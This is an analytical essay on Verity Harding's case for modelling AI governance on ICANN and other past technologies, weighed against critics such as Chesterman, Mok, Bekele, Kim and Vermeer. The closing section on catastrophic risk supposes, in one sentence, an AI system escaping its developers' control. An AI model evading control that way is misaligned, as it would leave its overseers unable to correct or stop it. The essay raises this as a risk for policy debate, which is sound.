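Harding praises ICANN but doesn't go so far as to propose an equivalent for AI. Chesterman, who reviewed her book alongside two other histories of technology, found that none of the three explicitly gives international law or institutions the leading role in regulating AI. A few months before the book came out, Harding said in ai@cam's *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?* (2023) that "we don't need lots of new institutions" and should make better use of the existing ones. Her example was the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, whose network of AI experts she had belonged to. The network produced the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which the G20 adopted in 2019. She thought a UN treaty on AI unlikely, though she hoped countries could cooperate on climate science and reject lethal autonomous weapons.

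### Harding's argument

Her case concerns how societies should make decisions about AI more than which organisation should make them. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Democratic societies have steered powerful new technologies before, through political choices that inventors and companies did not make alone.
2. In the case of internet names, the American government brought quarrelling parties to a decision, and people from outside the technical community took part.
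3. Rivals can agree on rules for a technology while they compete over it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Outer Space Treaty.
4. Governments lose the standing to argue for such rules when their own use of the technology contradicts them, as American and British surveillance did.
5. AI is similar enough to these earlier technologies, and its rules are unsettled enough, for the same methods to work.

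Democracies should include non-technologists in decisions about AI, let governments guide those decisions, cooperate with rivals where they can, and set an example in their own use of AI.

Anyone who wants an ICANN for AI must also assume that ICANN's structure, and not only the process that led to it, would suit AI. Harding's 2020 warning against superimposing past lessons on the present counts against that assumption. The warning matters especially for the internet's open architecture. An open standard is a published rule for exchanging data that anyone may follow, whereas an open-weight AI model is a finished product that anyone may download and run. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher who has long taken part in ICANN, calls the two unrelated. A government could reasonably favour open standards and still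 worry about open models, since nobody can recall a dangerous model after people have copied it.

Harding's argument depends mainly on the claim that AI is similar enough to the technologies she compares it with. She describes AI as "a blank sheet for global norms", like space in the mid-twentieth century, which Chesterman considers an exaggeration. Harding does not extend the likeness to the atomic bomb. In her interview with the BCG Henderson Institute, she warned that if AI is an arms race, "anything goes in pursuit of winning", and that talking about the race makes it real.

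Chesterman agrees that the nuclear comparison has limits, because nuclear technology depends on particular materials while AI is hard even to define. But he suggests that restrictions on weapons of mass destruction would have made a better example of control than the cases Harding chose. Harding mainly objects to how talk of bombs affects politicians. That objection doesn't rule out learning from nuclear institutions, since a government can study how inspectors work without believing it is in a race.

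### From American leadership to the middle powers

In the book, Harding looked largely to the US government for leadership. Near the end, she argued that the United States had another chance to lead, half a century after the Outer Space Treaty, and she drew on Warren Buffett's advice that the singer Bono should appeal to America's greatness rather than its conscience.

American policy has since moved the other way. The Loop's *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* describes the Trump administration's July 2025 plan as sidelining multilateral cooperation in favour of "trusted networks" of like-minded allies. The United States was one of 88 signatories to a declaration on AI at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but its delegation rejected "global governance of AI", according to an article in CircleID. This position leaves room for voluntary declarations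 and deals with particular countries, but not for an international body with authority over American companies.

Harding now puts more of her hope in middle powers, states with real but limited weight in AI. In a WIRED interview, *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (Khalili, 2026), she gave the example of a coalition of Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the UK. India would bring scale, the UK talent and start-ups, and Canada critical minerals. Together, the members would have more leverage than any has alone and would not have to align with one superpower. She called competition "normal and healthy" and supported sovereign AI capacity in Europe, but thought it unrealistic for every country to build everything itself. She pointed out that even the United States and China depend on other countries for some of what they need.

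Harding makes a similar case in the June 2026 essay collection. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), she accepts that nations will compete over AI but argues that calling this an arms race encourages nationalism and sidelines countries such as the UK. Another contributor, the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono, draws on Japan's experience to warn that middle powers can also lose influence through complacency.

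ICANN has become much less prominent in Harding's public argument. She does not mention it in the WIRED interview, and in the collection she offers the space race as the analogy for policymakers to follow. This makes sense given her new emphasis on the middle powers. ICANN began when one dominant government decided to hand over a task, and the middle powers have no such task to give up.

The coalition would also have to overcome old disagreements. India proposed a UN committee on internet policy in 2011, and in Dubai the next year South Korea signed the telecommunications treaty that Canada, Japan, France and the UK refused to sign. Harding told Khalili what each member could contribute, but not what rules they would agree on or how they would settle disputes.

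Harding's research with colleagues offers a partial answer: countries may not need the same rules. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Moving beyond competition* (2024), a paper from her project, proposed cooperation field by field, in health, agriculture, education, cybersecurity and the environment. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) examined 327 policy documents from the African Union, the G20 and two Asian and Pacific forums, ASEAN and APEC. They found that all four bodies prioritised the same ten themes, and argued that different rules can achieve equivalent results.

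Aleksei Turobov, the project's research lead, gives transparency as an example in *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026). He writes that APEC members rely on officials who keep final authority over decisions made with AI, while ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI has affected a decision about them. He counts both as ways to let people examine and contest such decisions, which seems too generous, because a woman refused a loan may learn that software refused her and still find nobody with the power to reverse the decision. Some of the aims also conflict. The African Union wants sovereignty over data and APEC wants data to cross borders freely, and a hospital can't handle its records in a way that satisfies both. The documents are good evidence that governments share concerns, but weaker evidence that their rules would work together.

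### Narrow remit, weak remedies

Sophia Bekele's CircleID article, which reported the American position in New Delhi, is mostly an attack on ICANN as a template for AI. Her first objection is that ICANN manages an address book, whereas AI affects jobs, elections and military strategy. Harding can reply that she recommends ICANN's way of reaching agreement, not its remit. That is fair, but the method is hard to separate from the remit. People who disagreed about pornography, privacy and the role of the state could work together in ICANN partly because they did not have to settle those questions there, whereas a body for AI would face them from the start.

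Bekele also argues that people who win a case against ICANN often gain very little. She has a direct interest, since her company, DotConnectAfrica, applied for .africa. An independent review found that ICANN's board had broken its own bylaws, but an American court later blocked her lawsuit without ruling on the evidence, and a rival with the African Union's support got the domain. The company that applied for .INC, .LLC and .LLP also won its review. ICANN had to pay it $235,000 in fees, but by Bekele's account it never got the domains. The dispute over .persiangulf lasted eleven years, until the panel dismissed it in January 2026 because the claimant company had been dissolved since 2018, which nobody had noticed.

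These cases weaken the idea that ICANN offers a model of accountability, but they do less damage to Harding's claim about participation. In the .africa dispute, African governments used ICANN's government committee to oppose an African company. Bekele sees this as outsiders losing their voice, but the governments would probably say they had used theirs. An AI body that promised poorer countries a voice would need to decide whether it meant their governments, their companies or their citizens.

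Mok replied to Bekele in the comments that he too rejects ICANN as a model for AI. She answered by quoting a 2024 post in which he had called it a "potential model". Mok does want to keep ICANN's wider participation. ICANN was imperfect, but civil society had a place in it from the start, and he sees nothing similar in AI, where companies and governments make the decisions. On this point Mok, though a critic of the comparison, is close to Harding.

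### Private companies in place of public contractors

Mok attributes the difference to ICANN's unusually good luck. The internet was only just becoming commercial, its engineers were already used to debating how to run it, and the American government wanted to give the task away. Large companies controlled AI before anyone began to discuss institutions for it. ICANN also had a source of income. Every domain name must be unique, so registries can charge for each one, and ICANN takes a share. An AI body would have no such revenue and would probably depend on funding from governments or the companies it was supposed to influence.

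In *Nobody's Blueprint* (2026), Eunji Emily Kim, a researcher at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, argues that governments kept some influence over the internet even after companies arrived because public agencies had designed the framework in which it grew. Private laboratories, by contrast, built the foundations of modern AI themselves. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024.

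Kim somewhat overstates how firmly the state directed the internet. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the RAND Corporation, describes the American government as a funder that let others work as they chose. The engineers' standards body refused a government request to change its protocols so that agencies could more easily intercept communications. But Kim is right that no government has the power over the leading AI companies that Washington's contracts gave it over the naming system in 1998, and this is the point that matters most for Harding's second premise.

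Governments still have other kinds of power. By June 2026 the Trump administration had "effectively forced" Anthropic to withdraw its latest model from the market, as Khalili put it to Harding. But this was one government acting for its own reasons, and it created no common rules.

Kim prefers the regulation of genetically modified organisms as a model. In the 1990s governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to show that they were safe, without trying to build the technology or control its inventors. Harding left modified crops out of the book, but the example might have helped her here. A government can set terms for AI in hospitals or benefit offices without owning a laboratory or waiting for a treaty. The drawback is that each government sets its own terms, as Europe and the United States did with crops.

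### What would keep countries in?

Even governments that dislike ICANN stay in the common root of the domain name system. If France left, for example, it would risk cutting its companies and users off from everyone else. This gives ICANN an advantage that an institution can't get through good procedure.

If France instead left an international body that tested AI models before release, French models would work just as well, and their makers would save the cost of the tests. Mok explains the difference by saying that people once wanted "one world, one Internet", whereas nobody sane wants "one world, one AI". Governments usually see having a separate national AI as a gain, although they see a separate national internet as a loss.

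Advanced chips are the nearest thing AI has to the internet's root zone, because few companies can make them and a country cut off from them suffers quickly. But the root becomes more useful to everyone as more people share it, while a chip in one data centre is not available to another. Control over chips can force a country to comply for a while without making it want to stay, and a supplier that uses chips as leverage gives its customers a strong reason to find another supplier.

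Access to customers looks more promising. If public agencies in all six of Harding's middle powers bought only AI systems that had passed the same tests, companies would have a reason to submit to the tests, and a stronger one as more countries joined. This would combine her coalition with Kim's proposal that governments set conditions for AI in public services. It would still bind participants less strongly than the internet's root does, because a company with enough customers elsewhere could ignore the tests.

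Turobov sees the lack of a single centre as a strength, since other forums stay open when a political quarrel blocks one of them. This does make the system more resilient, but it also lets a government or company that dislikes the rules in one forum go to another.

The Partnership on AI, which Harding co-founded, shows how easily members can leave a voluntary body. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft launched it in 2016 and brought in charities and academics. Baidu, its first Chinese member, joined in 2018 and left in 2020. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes. Neither gave up anything it needed to operate. Unlike ICANN, the Partnership has no root zone or contracts through which to enforce its guidance.

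The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the support of many more governments but no more power to bind anyone. The UN scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in May 2027. The Dialogue's mandate calls for a plenary open to governments, companies and civil society, and for a report from a new scientific panel. Writing just before the first meeting, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) praise the Dialogue's open consultations in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, but report that groups proposing side events heard very late whether they had a place, which made it hard to arrange travel. Such delays usually hurt small organisations from distant countries most.

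They advise the Dialogue to build on the Internet Governance Forum, avoid top-down rules and track whether participants keep their commitments. The Dialogue is much closer to that forum, which makes no decisions, than to ICANN. It could still help Harding's cause by giving outsiders a regular place to speak, which the UN often fails to do. Chesterman points out that the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, passed in March 2024, did little more about companies than encourage them to obey existing law.

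### Catastrophic risk

All this assumes that mistakes are survivable. When somebody puts a wrong entry into the root zone, websites become unreachable until somebody corrects it. If an AI system helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, or escaped its developers' control, it might be impossible to undo the damage.

Vermeer sees the main difference between the two technologies as safety. The early internet posed no obvious danger to people, whereas people have worried about AI's dangers from the beginning. He therefore thinks the internet's style of governance suits AI only if the risks are minimal. If the risks are grave and dangerous systems need scarce equipment that inspectors can track, he would use the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material, as a model. If people can build dangerous systems cheaply on ordinary computers, he thinks controls on hardware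 may fail and the governance of genetic engineering is a better model.

Genetic engineering provides the best evidence that voluntary restraint can work. In the 1970s scientists worried about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and called for a pause on some experiments, which laboratories everywhere observed. In 1975 about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming the work. But the field was small and its members broadly agreed about the danger. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies despite public warnings and China's own rules. When campaigners called for a pause in AI development in 2023, even many who signed the appeal ignored it.

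Harding's recent statements don't directly address how anyone would stop a company or state that refused to cooperate. The worst case she described to Khalili was political, with governments taking excessive control of AI and weaker countries becoming "vassal states". She also expected AI to be less safe in that case, because countries would have lost the habit of working together. She accepted that some people had sincerely come to believe that AI is dangerous, but listed this belief as one source of the arms-race story.

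A voluntary body could help by agreeing on tests and spreading warnings between countries that otherwise barely talk. It could not enter a data centre against the owner's wishes or block the release of a model, and it would have the least influence over developers who did not value its opinion. Only governments, acting alone or by treaty, can provide those powers. Chesterman sees no political appetite for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and notes that the agency was created after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If the risks are as grave as many AI researchers believe, Harding's premise that government should guide the process is too weak, because somebody would need the legal power to stop developers.
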